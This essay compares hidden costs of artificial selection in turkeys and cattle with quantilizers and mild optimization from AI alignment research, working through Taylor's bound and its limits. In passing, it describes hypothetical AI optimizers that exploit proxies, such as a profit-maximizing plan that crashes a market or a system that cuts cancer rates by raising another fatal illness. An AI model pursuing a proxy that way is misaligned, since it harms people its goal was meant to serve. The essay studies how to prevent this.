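# Does mild optimization avoid hidden costs? Evidence from correlated responses in artificial selection

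## Artificial selection, its side effects and the case for milder optimization

Artificial selection is the deliberate choice of which animals or plants become parents, so that later generations have more of a trait that people want. Breeders have used it to raise yields in every major farm species, but the gains have often come with harm to other traits. In the well-documented case of the commercial turkey, breeders selected for heavy birds with broad breasts. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority, cites a comparison of commercial turkeys hatched in 2003 with a randomly bred line from 1966. The commercial birds were twice as heavy and reached slaughter weight in half the time. But commercial males have trouble passing semen to the hens, and artificial insemination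 has been standard on commercial farms since the 1960s. Julie Long, a poultry researcher at the US Department of Agriculture, said in Inside Science's *The Globe-Trotting Turkey* (2011) that in the commercial industry "there are no birds that naturally mate."

Size is not the only reason for artificial insemination, because the males' claws also injure hens during mating. The comparison with the 1966 line found no difference in mortality, but heavier turkeys lay fewer eggs, and in one statistical model that Nielsen and colleagues cite, each unit of genetic improvement in body weight comes with a loss of 0.27 units of walking ability. Nobody chose parents for bad legs or failed matings. Artificial insemination may even have made the mating problem worse, because it lets males that would once have left no offspring father as many as any other.

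The *target trait* is the trait on which the breeder chooses parents, and a *hidden cost* is harm to anything the selection rule does not measure or reward. For the turkey breeders, body weight was a target trait and failed matings were a hidden cost. How closely do hidden costs follow the strength of selection, and would breeders have avoided them by selecting less hard? These questions also matter in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because researchers there have proposed limiting how hard a system optimizes. The turkey comparison cannot answer them because it compares decades of selection with none. A better test would start from one stock and select some lines hard and others gently. Interpreting such a test requires knowing what "hard" means to a breeder.

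### One generation of selection

The breeder measures the target trait in every candidate and keeps the best fraction as parents. Keeping every candidate above a cut-off and none below it is called *truncation selection*, and the fraction kept is the *proportion selected*. A smaller proportion means stronger selection.

The parents' average is now higher than the average of all the candidates. Breeders call this gap the selection differential, S. Its size depends partly on how much the candidates vary, so a gap of one kilogram may be large in one flock and trivial in another. *Selected proportion and selection intensity*, from the Dutch agricultural knowledge platform Groen Kennisnet, therefore divides S by the phenotypic standard deviation, σ_P, a measure of the trait's spread among the candidates. The result is the *selection intensity*, i = S/σ_P, the number of standard deviations by which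 the average parent exceeds the average candidate.

Offspring do not inherit all of that advantage. A bird may be heavy because of its genes or because it found more feed, and its weight alone does not show which. *Heritability*, h², is the share of the trait's total variance that comes from additive genetic effects, meaning the effects of individual gene variants that add up and that parents pass on. It is written h² = σ²_A/σ²_P, where σ²_A is the additive genetic variance and σ²_P the total variance.

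Beavis, Lamkey and Mahama, in *Selection Response*, show why this ratio governs the response. Plot the offspring's trait against the average of their two parents. The slope of the line is the covariance of offspring and parental average, divided by the variance of the parental average. The covariance is ½σ²_A. Averaging two parents halves the ordinary variance, so the divisor is ½σ²_P. The halves cancel and the slope is h². If the parents exceed the population average by S, their offspring should exceed it by R = h²S, and putting iσ_P in place of S gives the *breeder's equation*:

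R = i × h² × σ_P

In a hypothetical flock, weight has a standard deviation of 1 kg and a heritability of 0.4. If only the heaviest 10% breed, the selection intensity is 1.76, so the parents average 1.76 kg above the flock mean and their offspring about 0.70 kg above it. If the heavier half breed, the intensity is 0.80 and the offspring average 0.32 kg above the mean.

Genetically, the change consists of small shifts in the frequencies of many gene variants. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, a chapter of an open online textbook, illustrates this with a simulated population in which the average individual carries 100 trait-raising variants. The selected parents carry 108 on average, and so do their offspring. The frequency of a trait-raising variant has risen from 50% to 54%, but the offspring vary almost as much as the population did before, which leaves plenty of variation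 for the next round of selection. If heritability (h²) and S both stay constant, n generations of selection move the trait's average by n × h² × S.

*Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability* stresses that heritability is a statistic of one trait in one population at one time. It changes as the population's make-up changes, so the breeder's equation works best over a few generations, and long projections that assume a fixed h² may be unreliable.

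### How intensity depends on the proportion selected

If a trait follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the proportion selected determines the intensity of selection. The values below come from Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, which simplifies a table in Falconer and Mackay's 1996 textbook.

| Proportion selected | Selection intensity (i) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 1.27 |
| 20% | 1.40 |
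| 10% | 1.76 |
| 5% | 2.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 |

Intensity rises slowly as the proportion kept shrinks. A breeder who goes from keeping half the candidates to keeping one in a hundred cuts the number of parents fiftyfold but raises the intensity only a little more than threefold. Keeping one in ten thousand, a further hundredfold cut, raises it only to 3.96. The tail of a bell curve thins so quickly that the few candidates beyond a high cut-off are barely above it, so raising the cut-off slightly excludes most of them.

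Extremely strict selection therefore adds little. Relaxing the rule from the top 1% to the top 10% gives up about a third of each generation's gain but keeps ten times as many parents. That may be a good trade for reducing some harmful side effects. But if a side effect grows in proportion to the gain, relaxing the rule reduces it by only about a third too.

The proportion selected also doesn't show how many parents there are. *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* points out that a breeder can raise the selection intensity, i, either by keeping fewer candidates or by testing more of them. Selecting the top 10% gives five parents from 50 birds but a thousand from 10,000. The intensity is nearly the same in both cases, but the risk of inbreeding is much higher with five parents.

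### Where the side effects come from

The breeder's equation includes only the target trait, which breeders have often chosen for convenience. In *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, a review of livestock breeding, van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) note that programs favored traits that are easy to record, such as growth, which also tend to have moderate to high heritability and so respond fast. Breeders long neglected fertility and health, which are costly to record and respond slowly to direct selection. A neglected trait gets worse, though, only if something connects it to the choice of parents.

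The most direct connection is *pleiotropy*, in which one gene affects several traits. This can happen because the gene's product acts on more than one target in the body, or because it belongs to a chain of reactions with more than one end result (Chebib and Guillaume, 2021, *Pleiotropy or linkage?*). In cattle, a disabled copy of the myostatin gene increases muscle but makes calving harder, so a breeder who selects for muscle also selects for difficult births.

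Separate genes can have a similar effect through *linkage*, which means that they lie close together on a chromosome. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, a process called recombination. An exchange seldom falls between close neighbors, so they are usually inherited together, and a harmful variant can spread because the one next to it is useful. Given enough generations, recombination can separate the two variants, but it cannot separate two effects of a single gene. Slow selection gives recombination more time, which is one reason a milder rule might matter more for linked genes than for pleiotropic ones.

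Pleiotropy and linkage both produce a *genetic correlation*, a correlation between the inherited values of two traits. Selection on one trait then shifts the other, and breeders call that shift a *correlated response*. It can be good or bad. For example, turkeys with better inherited walking ability also tend to survive longer, so selection for walking ability should also improve survival.

Inbreeding can cause harm without any genetic link to the target trait. When only a few animals become parents, their descendants are soon related to one another. Offspring of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of the same rare harmful variant, whose effect a single healthy copy would have masked, so fertility and health decline. The same decline would occur if breeders chose equally few parents at random. But selection gives them a reason to use few parents, and artificial insemination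 lets one admired male father a large share of a breed.

Selection can also push a trait beyond what the body can cope with. An animal has limited feed, space and energy to divide among growth, reproduction and defense against disease. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* quotes a 1998 review in which Rauw and colleagues wrote that selection for high production leaves fewer resources for other demands, such as coping with stress. Nielsen and colleagues report that selecting turkeys for meat has left proportionally less room in the body cavity, with organs too small to support the bird fully. Such harm may be negligible for many generations and then increase steeply, so a breeder who extrapolates from the early generations will underestimate it.

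### Goodhart's law and the idea of mild optimization

A breeder who selects on weight is using it as a proxy for a healthy and productive bird, which is harder to measure. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the point its familiar general form, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an introduction to open problems in the theory of AI agents, explains four mechanisms behind this. First, a proxy may be only a noisy sign of the goal, so that the highest scorers disappoint, as when offspring fall short of their selected parents because heritability is below one. Second, the proxy may be correlated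 with the goal without causing it, so that increasing the proxy does nothing for the goal. Third, hard optimization may reach extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Fourth, other agents may manipulate the proxy. The third problem is especially hard to foresee because it may not appear at all under weak optimization. Weight may be a fair sign of health in an ordinary flock, since sick birds grow poorly, but a breeder could not infer from this that birds twice as heavy would be healthy.

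If the trouble comes from optimizing too hard, an obvious remedy is to optimize less. *Mild optimization* means pursuing a goal without pushing for the most extreme solution available. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI system told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without using vast resources to raise the probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999. The hope is that weaker optimization will do less to expose any flaws in the goal.

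Accepting any solution that is "good enough" does not achieve this, because the most extreme solution is also good enough. A *quantilizer*, proposed by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, instead picks at random from the top fraction of a set of options ranked by the proxy. Under certain assumptions, this caps the expected harm. A breeder who keeps the top tenth of a flock seems to do something similar.

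Goodhart's law does not imply that less optimization is always better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that some proxies never turn harmful and that stronger optimization does not always lower the true goal. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how often extreme values occur in the goal and in the error that separates the proxy from it. If extreme values are more common in the goal, further optimization keeps helping. As extreme errors come to dominate, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Breeding could in principle fall anywhere in this range, and the effect on legs may differ from the effect on fertility.

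### Equal time and equal gain

Suppose one breeder of the invented flock keeps the top 10% in each generation and another keeps the top half. If heritability and spread hold steady, after ten generations the strict breeder's birds are 7.0 kg heavier than their ancestors and the mild breeder's are 3.2 kg heavier. An *equal-time comparison* is between the two lines at generation ten. An *equal-gain comparison* is between the strict line at generation ten and the mild line at generation 22, when it has also gained 7.0 kg.

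Suppose leg health falls by one point for every kilogram gained. The mild rule then only delays the harm, and it delays the benefit equally. The mild line looks better at equal time, when it has lost 3.2 points and the strict line 7.0, but at equal gain both have lost 7.0. A breeder content with a gain of 3.2 kg could have reached it in about five generations under the strict rule, with the same loss of leg health, and then stopped.

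Inbreeding is different, because mild selection lowers both its rate per generation and its final level. If both flocks have the same number of candidates, the mild breeder keeps five times as many parents, and inbreeding builds up at roughly a fifth of the rate. After 22 generations, the mild line is still less than half as inbred as the strict line is after ten.

Mild selection can also do worse than strict selection if a side effect builds up each generation however strict the selection is. An example would be new harmful mutations that survive because farm life shelters the animals from natural selection. Both lines would carry the same burden after the same number of generations. But the mild line needs more than twice as many generations to reach the same gain, so by then it would carry more than twice the burden.

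If a cost begins only past some threshold, say a gain of 5 kg, comparing the lines after equal time can mislead badly. The mild line shows no damage after ten generations because it has not yet gained 5 kg. If both breeders aim for 7 kg, both lines will cross the threshold, and it would take a limit on the trait itself to spare the birds.

Breeders usually plan in terms of time. Groen Kennisnet's *Selection response* describes how they can predict, before picking any animals, the gain from selecting a larger or smaller proportion. A program that falls behind its competitors each year may not survive to its twenty-second generation. Comparing lines after equal time is therefore the practical choice when the deadline is fixed, but comparing them at equal gain is a stricter test of the rule because it removes the advantage a mild line gets merely from having changed less.

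## How quantilizers limit harm, and how far breeding resembles one

Taylor's quantilizer starts from a *base distribution*, a set of options with a probability attached to each. For an AI system, the options might be actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them, an example from *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work. The quantilizer ranks the options by the proxy and works down from the top until their base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q. It then draws one option at random from this top group. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the top tenth. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the highest-scoring option.

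The draw keeps the relative odds within the top group. If γ(a) is the base probability of option a, then its probability under the quantilizer, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines it, is

Q(a) = γ(a)/q

for every option above the cut-off and zero for every option below it. An option exactly at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains. No option, then, becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

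Taylor's bound on harm follows in one step. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of option a, and suppose it is never negative. The expected cost is the sum of each option's cost times its probability. Since no probability has grown more than 1/q-fold,

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01. The designer doesn't have to know which options are harmful for this bound to hold.

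Suppose human traders are equally likely to follow any of 1,000 plans. The plan with the highest expected profit would crash the market, causing 1,000 units of hidden harm, and the other 999 do no hidden harm. A human trader then causes 1 unit of harm on average, and a maximizer causes 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 plans with the highest expected profit, so it crashes the market one time in a hundred and causes 10 units on average. With q = 0.01 it causes 100. In both cases the harm equals the bound.

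Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy score. If a rule made some option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, a hidden cost that fell on that option alone would break the guarantee. Since the hidden cost could fall on any option, this cap applies to all of them. The highest expected score within the cap comes from raising the highest-scoring options to 1/q times their base probability until the total reaches one. That happens when the selection includes the top fraction q of the base distribution, which makes the rule a quantilizer.

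Arbital describes the same reasoning as a contest with an adversary who can make any improbable outcome arbitrarily bad. If a rule aims at one excellent outcome, the adversary can easily ruin it, so it is safer to spread the probability over many good outcomes. Taylor's *Another view of quantilizers* (2016) connects this to Goodhart's law. A proxy can be accurate on average over the base distribution and still rate a rare option far too highly, because a rare option hardly affects the average. If the proxy's average accuracy is all one can trust, a quantilizer is the best choice.

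### How small should q be?

A smaller q raises the proxy score but loosens the guarantee. Carey writes the guaranteed result as the average proxy score of the top group minus k/q, where k is the largest average hidden cost the base distribution could have. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top group's average, in standard deviations above the base average, is the selection intensity, i. The table shows the guarantee, i − k/q, for two invented values of k, also in standard deviations.

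| Fraction q | Average score (i) | Guarantee if k = 0.05 | Guarantee if k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 1.27 | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.26 | −0.24 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 1.06 | −1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | −2.33 | −17.33 |

Halving q doubles the possible harm, but each halving adds less to the score than the last. Of the fractions in the table, 10% gives the best guarantee when k is 0.05, and 25% does when k is 0.20. In both cases, the guarantee at 1% is worse than doing nothing. These are worst cases, so the actual result could be much better. Choosing q sensibly requires an estimate of a cost that, by definition, nobody has been measuring. Demski and Garrabrant leave open how to estimate the error and how to set an acceptable level of risk.

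### What the guarantee assumes

The bound holds only if the cost is never negative, so an option's hidden effects may be harmful but not beneficial. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 trading plans each do 100 units of hidden harm and another 100 each bring 100 units of hidden benefit. The average hidden cost in the base distribution is then zero, and so is the bound, which is ten times that average. But if the harmful plans happen to be the 100 most profitable, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only from them and causes 100 units of harm. The designer could restore the bound by counting the harms and ignoring the benefits. The base cost would then be 10 units and the bound 100, which is correct but gives no protection. MIRI reports a related warning from Taylor that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

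Carey relaxed the assumption that hidden effects can only be harmful. If hidden benefits are possible but limited to some size b, the guarantee falls by a further (1 − q)b/q, which is 9b for q = 0.1. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only copying the base distribution keeps any guarantee. If harms have a limit and benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or maximizing, and never from a quantilizer in between. Breeding doesn't obviously satisfy the original assumption, since a correlated response can be good as well as bad.

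The base distribution must also be safe, because the bound is a multiple of the risk already in it. If one base action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most one chance in 100,000 of disaster. If one in twenty is disastrous, the chance may be as high as one in two. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to reduce cancer rates, which could do so by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if the action is rare in the base distribution, but nothing else in the rule screens out perverse actions.

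### Rare disasters and unavoidable costs

Quantilizers work best when the very few highest-scoring options are disastrous but the rest do little harm, including a larger number that score well and a majority that score modestly. A maximizer picks one of the disastrous options, while a quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q and usually misses them. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. If q is too large, the quantilizer chooses from too many mediocre options, and if q is too small, only the disastrous ones are left.

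In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a result of this kind for an agent that explores a set of states, some of which are corrupt, meaning that the reward the agent observes there is false. After visiting every state, the agent picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. If few states are corrupt, it does almost as well as possible. The best threshold is one minus the square root of the corrupt fraction, so with 1% of states corrupt it is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method relies on high-reward states far outnumbering corrupt ones.

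When a high score is impossible without the harm, Taylor's bound still holds but doesn't help the breeder. In the invented flock, each kilogram gained lowers leg health by a point whether the breeder keeps the top tenth or the top half, so the breeder needs a better proxy than weight.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small worked example to compare proxy errors on rare outputs with errors on common ones. The base distribution had an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrated rare, poor outputs, unrestricted optimization raised the true reward to about 0.67, then lowered it to 0.40 as the optimization became stronger. A limited method stopped at 0.60. When the proxy instead overrated an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start, and the limited method could end up with a true reward of only 0.04 while the proxy was at 0.87.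 The limited method wasn't a quantilizer, but a quantilizer also stays close to the base distribution, which offers little protection from an error that is already common there.

### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

One objection is that a quantilizer amounts to a maximizer with a short output. Narrowing the options to the top fraction q takes log₂(1/q) bits, which is 1 bit for the top half, 3.3 for the top tenth and 6.6 for the top hundredth. Suppose a maximizer can output only n bits but can refer to entries in a numbered list of random strategies. About one strategy in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so a list a few times 2ⁿ entries long will almost certainly contain one, and its number takes only slightly more than n bits to write. The maximizer therefore scores about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ. The quantilizer also scores roughly as well as the maximizer if short strategies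 are common enough in the base distribution. Researchers had already considered making AI safe by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea, so on this view they should not be satisfied with quantilizers either.

The usual reply is that a quantilizer's performance depends on its base distribution. Suppose people steer a robot by joystick to make coffee and succeed about half the time. A quantilizer that draws from the best quarter of their attempts will do better than they do, while still doing things that people do. It is equivalent to a human imitator that receives two bits of help from a superintelligence. If the base distribution were random motor commands, almost all of which make the robot twitch on the floor, q would have to be extremely small for the robot to make coffee.

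The equivalence can even count in the quantilizer's favor. If the list contains N random draws from the base distribution, the chance that a given strategy is on it is at most N times that strategy's base probability. A maximizer that picks the best of the N therefore has the same cap on its chance of choosing any given strategy as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The objection is right that a limit on bits does not make a system safe by itself, because a few bits can select something terrible from a dangerous list. But if the base distribution is safe, the cap still limits the chance of a harmful choice, at least for a single decision. Designers might struggle to apply this in practice, and *Quantilization*, a reference page on the AI forum LessWrong, calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

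### One generation of truncation selection

A breeder who practices truncation selection chooses parents with a quantilizer. The options are the candidates, the base distribution is a random pick from the flock, the proxy is the target trait, and q is the proportion selected. In a flock of 100, a random pick gives each bird a 1% chance of being a given chick's parent. If the breeder keeps the best ten and mates them equally, each of the ten has a 10% chance and the other 90 have none.

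The match depends on treating the chosen parents equally. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* defines truncation selection this way: every individual above the threshold has the same probability of leaving offspring, however far above it is. A breeder who favors the best bird exceeds the cap. If one of the ten selected birds produces half of the chicks, its share is 50 times what it would be under random choice, and the bound rises from 10 to 50. Artificial insemination makes it easy to favor one male this much.

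Breeders also usually keep far fewer males than females. *Most of the long-term genetic gain from optimum-contribution selection can be realised* simulated a conventional scheme in which 10 sires and 300 dams produced 1,500 offspring. If half the offspring are male and the breeder picks the next parents only from these offspring, the proportion selected is 1.3% for males and 40% for females. The breeder is running two quantilizers, with bounds of 75 and 2.5. Each parent supplies half of an offspring's genes, so for a harm that comes from single gene copies, the combined bound is the average, about 39. Almost all of it comes from the males, which the total number of parents doesn't show.

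Taylor's guarantee works as intended for any harm that an individual bird carries. If one bird in 200 has a heart defect and the breeder keeps the heaviest tenth, at most one parent in 20 can have the defect, however strongly it is correlated with weight. The base distribution is also about as safe as a breeder could hope for, because it is made up of living birds whose health anyone can check.

### Where the match fails

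In a breeding program, the offspring of the selected birds replace the original flock and become the base distribution for the next round of selection. The bound on harm in the second round is relative to these offspring, whose average hidden cost may already be higher. A designer who builds a quantilizer on human behavior can keep using the same record of that behavior indefinitely. To do the same, a breeder would have to return to the original flock every round, and would then make no cumulative gain.

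The new base distribution also contains birds that the old one did not. Barton (2022) explains in *The "New Synthesis"* that the response to artificial selection comes mostly from variation present at the start, which recombination reshuffles into genotypes absent from the original population. In LibreTexts' simulated population, the average individual carried 100 of 200 possible trait-raising variants. If the genes are independent, fewer than one individual in a trillion carries 150. But if selection keeps adding eight per generation, the average passes 150 after little more than six generations. Taylor's bound does not cover options with a base probability of zero, and Carey proves that a rule which gives such an option any chance at all can do unlimited harm. The health of the original birds is therefore weak evidence about the health of their descendants.

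Inbreeding is outside the guarantee for another reason. The harm depends on which birds the breeder keeps together, so it comes from the set of parents and not from any one bird. The breeder could treat whole sets as the options, but then truncation selection is not mild. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 birds from 100, and the breeder always takes the set with the highest average weight, which is maximization. A quantilizer over sets would rank them all by average weight and draw one at random from the best tenth.

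Recessive genes cause a similar problem. A bird with one harmful copy and one healthy copy looks and performs like any other, so a breeder who checks the parents finds no harm. The harm appears in the offspring when two carriers mate, so it depends on the pair of parents. If a breeder keeps the top fraction q of birds, each parent's probability of being chosen can rise by a factor of up to 1/q, and the probability of a particular pair by up to 1/q². After one generation, selection can therefore multiply the expected harm by up to 100 if the breeder keeps the top tenth, and by up to 4 if the breeder keeps the top half.

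### How the bound grows over generations

Harms that come from single gene copies are the most favorable case because they have the smallest bounds. A gene copy passes through one parent per generation, and selection can make it up to 1/q times as common among the parents as in the flock. The next generation starts from this higher frequency, so the bound after t generations is (1/q)ᵗ.

Selecting the top 10% for one generation gives a selection intensity of 1.76, and selecting the top 50% gives 0.80. If the trait's variance and heritability stay constant, the mild breeder therefore needs 2.2 generations to gain as much as the strict breeder gains in one. The bound on harm is 10 for the strict breeder and 2 to the power 2.2, or about 4.6, for the mild breeder. Mild selection has the smaller bound even at equal gain, which is the harder test for it because it needs more generations.

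The table extends the calculation to the gain that the strict breeder makes in ten generations, which was 7.0 kg in the invented flock.

| Proportion selected | Generations needed | Bound on harm, relative to the original flock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | about 15 trillion |
| 10% | 10 | 10 billion |
| 25% | 13.8 | about 200 million |
| 50% | 22 | about 4 million |
| 90% | 90 | about 13,000 |

The contrast is even greater after equal time, with a bound of 1,024 for ten generations at 50% and 10 billion for ten at 10%. The milder rule therefore has the smaller bound in both comparisons. But a bound of 4 million is useless, because it would rule out a serious problem only if the original flock had less than one four-millionth of that problem, and no breeder could establish that by inspecting a few thousand birds. Discarding only the worst tenth would take ninety generations, and the resulting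 bound would still be too large to be of practical help.

The bound also stops being useful after a few generations. Suppose that single copies of harmful genes reduce the original birds' fertility by 5% on average. A flock can't lose more than all of its fertility, so a bound above 100% rules nothing out. The strict breeder's bound is 50% after one generation and 500% after two. The mild breeder's is 80% after four generations and 160% after five. While the bound is still below 100%, the invented flock gains 0.70 kg under the strict rule and 1.28 kg under the mild one. Mild selection gains nearly twice as much, but both gains are far short of 7 kg.

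None of these figures is a forecast. The difference between 10 billion and 4 million does not affect a harm that rises with weight, such as loss of leg health.

The assumption of constant variance probably makes the mild rule look a little worse than it is. *Deep scoping* simulated a breeding program in which truncation selection raised the average but also eliminated some favorable variants, which lowered the best result the population could reach. Barton describes a standard model in which many genes each have a tiny effect on the trait and variance declines only through inbreeding. The total response is then 2Nₑ times the first generation's change, where Nₑ is the *effective population size*, the size of an ideal randomly breeding population that would become inbred at the same rate. If keeping five times as many parents makes Nₑ five times as large, the mild breeder starts more slowly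 but can eventually gain about 2.3 times as much. The strict line's progress would slow sooner, so the mild line would catch up in fewer than 22 generations, with a bound somewhat below 4 million.

We can also count the bound's growth in bits. Each generation at 10% uses 3.3 bits of selection, so ten generations use 33, while twenty-two generations at 50% use 22. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, similarly measure the effect of selection by comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without it. They prove that the information a population accumulates can't exceed the cost of selection summed over generations. Their totals are much larger than the single-parent figures here because they cover whole populations, but their baseline is also useful for breeding. A selected line should be compared with what the same stock would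 have become without selection, which an experimenter can approximate with an unselected control line.

### Taylor's warning about repeated decisions

MIRI notes that Taylor had already found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two rounds and scores the total, and the base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. A quantilizer with q = 1/8 that treats each round separately will draw both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. The base distribution puts both numbers in that range one time in 64, so if harm occurs only when both are that high, the quantilizer makes it 64 times as likely. A quantilizer that treats the two rounds as one decision draws from the best eighth of all pairs, which makes the harm only eight times as likely but lowers the average score from 1.88 to 1.67.

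If the harms of separate rounds add up, the total stays within the original bound of 1/q however many rounds there are. Harms that depend on a combination of choices can exceed this bound. In an extreme example, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and each choice has a base probability of one half. Neither choice can become more than twice as likely, but a million of them, recorded as ones and zeros, could spell out a harmful computer program that another machine might run. A breeder who keeps the better half of the flock also makes only moderate choices, but each one builds on all the earlier ones.

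In theory, the remedy is to quantilize the whole sequence at once. For a breeder, that would mean imagining many flocks that breed at random for ten generations and picking one at random from the heaviest tenth. The bound would then be 10 for the entire program. It would also cover inbreeding and recessive genes, since each option is now a whole flock with its history. But random breeding changes a flock's average weight only by chance. In the invented flock, with an effective population size of 50, these chance changes have a standard deviation of about 0.28 kg after ten generations, so the chosen flock would be about 0.5 kg heavier than its ancestors. Ordinary selection of the top tenth would have added 7 kg. Arbital raises the same difficulty for AI systems, noting that a quantilizer will tend to fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable under the status quo.

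## Side effects that rise in step with the target trait

Taylor's bound gives the worst that a quantilizer could do. When a genetic correlation ties a hidden cost to the target trait, breeders can predict the harm they should actually expect. Call the target trait X and the other trait Y. One generation of selection on X changes Y by the correlated response

CR_Y = i × h_X × h_Y × r_G × σ_PY

Here i is the selection intensity on the target trait X, h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the heritabilities of X and Y, r_G is the genetic correlation between the two traits, and σ_PY is the phenotypic standard deviation of Y. If r_G is negative, genes that raise X tend to lower Y.

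The derivation of the formula starts with the chosen parents, whose records for X average i phenotypic standard deviations above the mean. Records reflect luck as well as genes, so the parents' *breeding values* for X, the values they can pass on, average only i × h_X standard deviations above the mean. For each standard deviation that breeding values for X rise, those for Y change by r_G standard deviations, so Y changes by i × h_X × r_G standard deviations of its breeding values. That standard deviation, σ_AY, equals h_Y × σ_PY, which gives the formula.

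Breeders sometimes use correlated responses on purpose. Harshman, Evans and Hardner (2016), in *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple*, used a version of the formula to predict how much selecting apples on instrument readings of qualities such as crispness would improve tasters' ratings of the same qualities. Keeping the best 5% of candidates instead of the best 10% raises the selection intensity from 1.76 to 2.06, which increases the predicted improvements in both the instrument readings and the tasters' ratings by 17%.

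### The cost of a unit of gain

The two responses rise together because both are proportional to i. The breeder's equation, R = i × h² × σ_P, gives a direct response in X of i × h_X × σ_AX, where σ_AX is the standard deviation of the breeding values for X. Dividing the correlated response by the direct response cancels both i and h_X:

CR_Y / R_X = r_G × σ_AY / σ_AX

This ratio is the size of the side effect per unit of gain in the target trait. It depends on the population's genes, not on where the breeder sets the cut-off.

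Suppose the target trait, X, has a heritability of 0.25 and a phenotypic standard deviation of 10, so its additive genetic standard deviation, σ_AX, is 5. Another trait, Y, has σ_AY = 3, and the genetic correlation between the two is −0.4. Each unit of genetic gain in X then lowers Y by 0.4 × 3/5, or 0.24 units.

| Proportion selected | Gain per generation | Cost per generation | Generations to gain 20 | Cost of gaining 20 |
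|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7 | 1.60 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.48 | 10.0 | 4.8 |

As with leg health in the invented flock, the milder rule only delays the harm. After five generations, the breeder who keeps half the candidates has lost 2.4 units of Y and gained 10 units of X, while the breeder who keeps a tenth has lost 5.3 units of Y and gained 22 of X. Limiting selection intensity reduces this kind of harm only by reducing the gain as well.

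The expected harm depends much less on the cut-off than Taylor's bound does. Selecting the top tenth instead of the top half raises the bound fivefold, but raises the expected harm per generation only 2.2-fold. More accurate records don't change the harm per unit of gain. They let the breeder identify the best genes for X more reliably, which speeds up the gain and the harm equally.

All this assumes that the genetic correlation and the two standard deviations stay constant. They usually don't.

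### Why genetic correlations change

Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, showed why predictions of correlated responses become inaccurate sooner than predictions of direct ones. The direct response depends on the genetic variance of the target trait, and every gene that affects the trait adds to that variance. The correlated response depends on the genetic covariance between the two traits, r_G × σ_AX × σ_AY, which a gene may increase or decrease. When the positive and negative contributions largely cancel, a small change in either can change the total a great deal.

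The covariance of −6 in the example above might consist of +10 from genes that raise both traits and −16 from genes that raise one and lower the other. If selection reduces the positive part by a tenth and increases the negative part by a tenth, the covariance becomes −8.6, which is 43% larger in magnitude. Even if all the contributions have the same sign, fewer genes usually contribute to the covariance than to the variance, so a change in one of them affects the covariance more.

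In one of a series of cases they worked through on a computer, Bohren and colleagues selected for a target trait for nine generations, keeping about 40% of the candidates each time. One gene affected only the target trait, one affected only a second trait, a helpful gene raised both, and a trade-off gene raised the target trait but lowered the second. All four genes had effects of the same size. The trade-off variant started at a frequency of 20% and the others at 50%.

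With those frequencies, the genetic correlation is about +0.14 at the start, so the formula predicts a small benefit to the second trait. Over the nine generations, the second trait instead fell by 0.39 standard deviations. A variant contributes most to the covariance when its frequency is 50%. Selection pushed the helpful variant from 50% toward 100%, while the trade-off variant rose through 50%. The trade-off variant also had more room to rise, 80 percentage points compared with 50 for the helpful one. The breeder's early estimate of the genetic correlation was accurate only for the start of the process.

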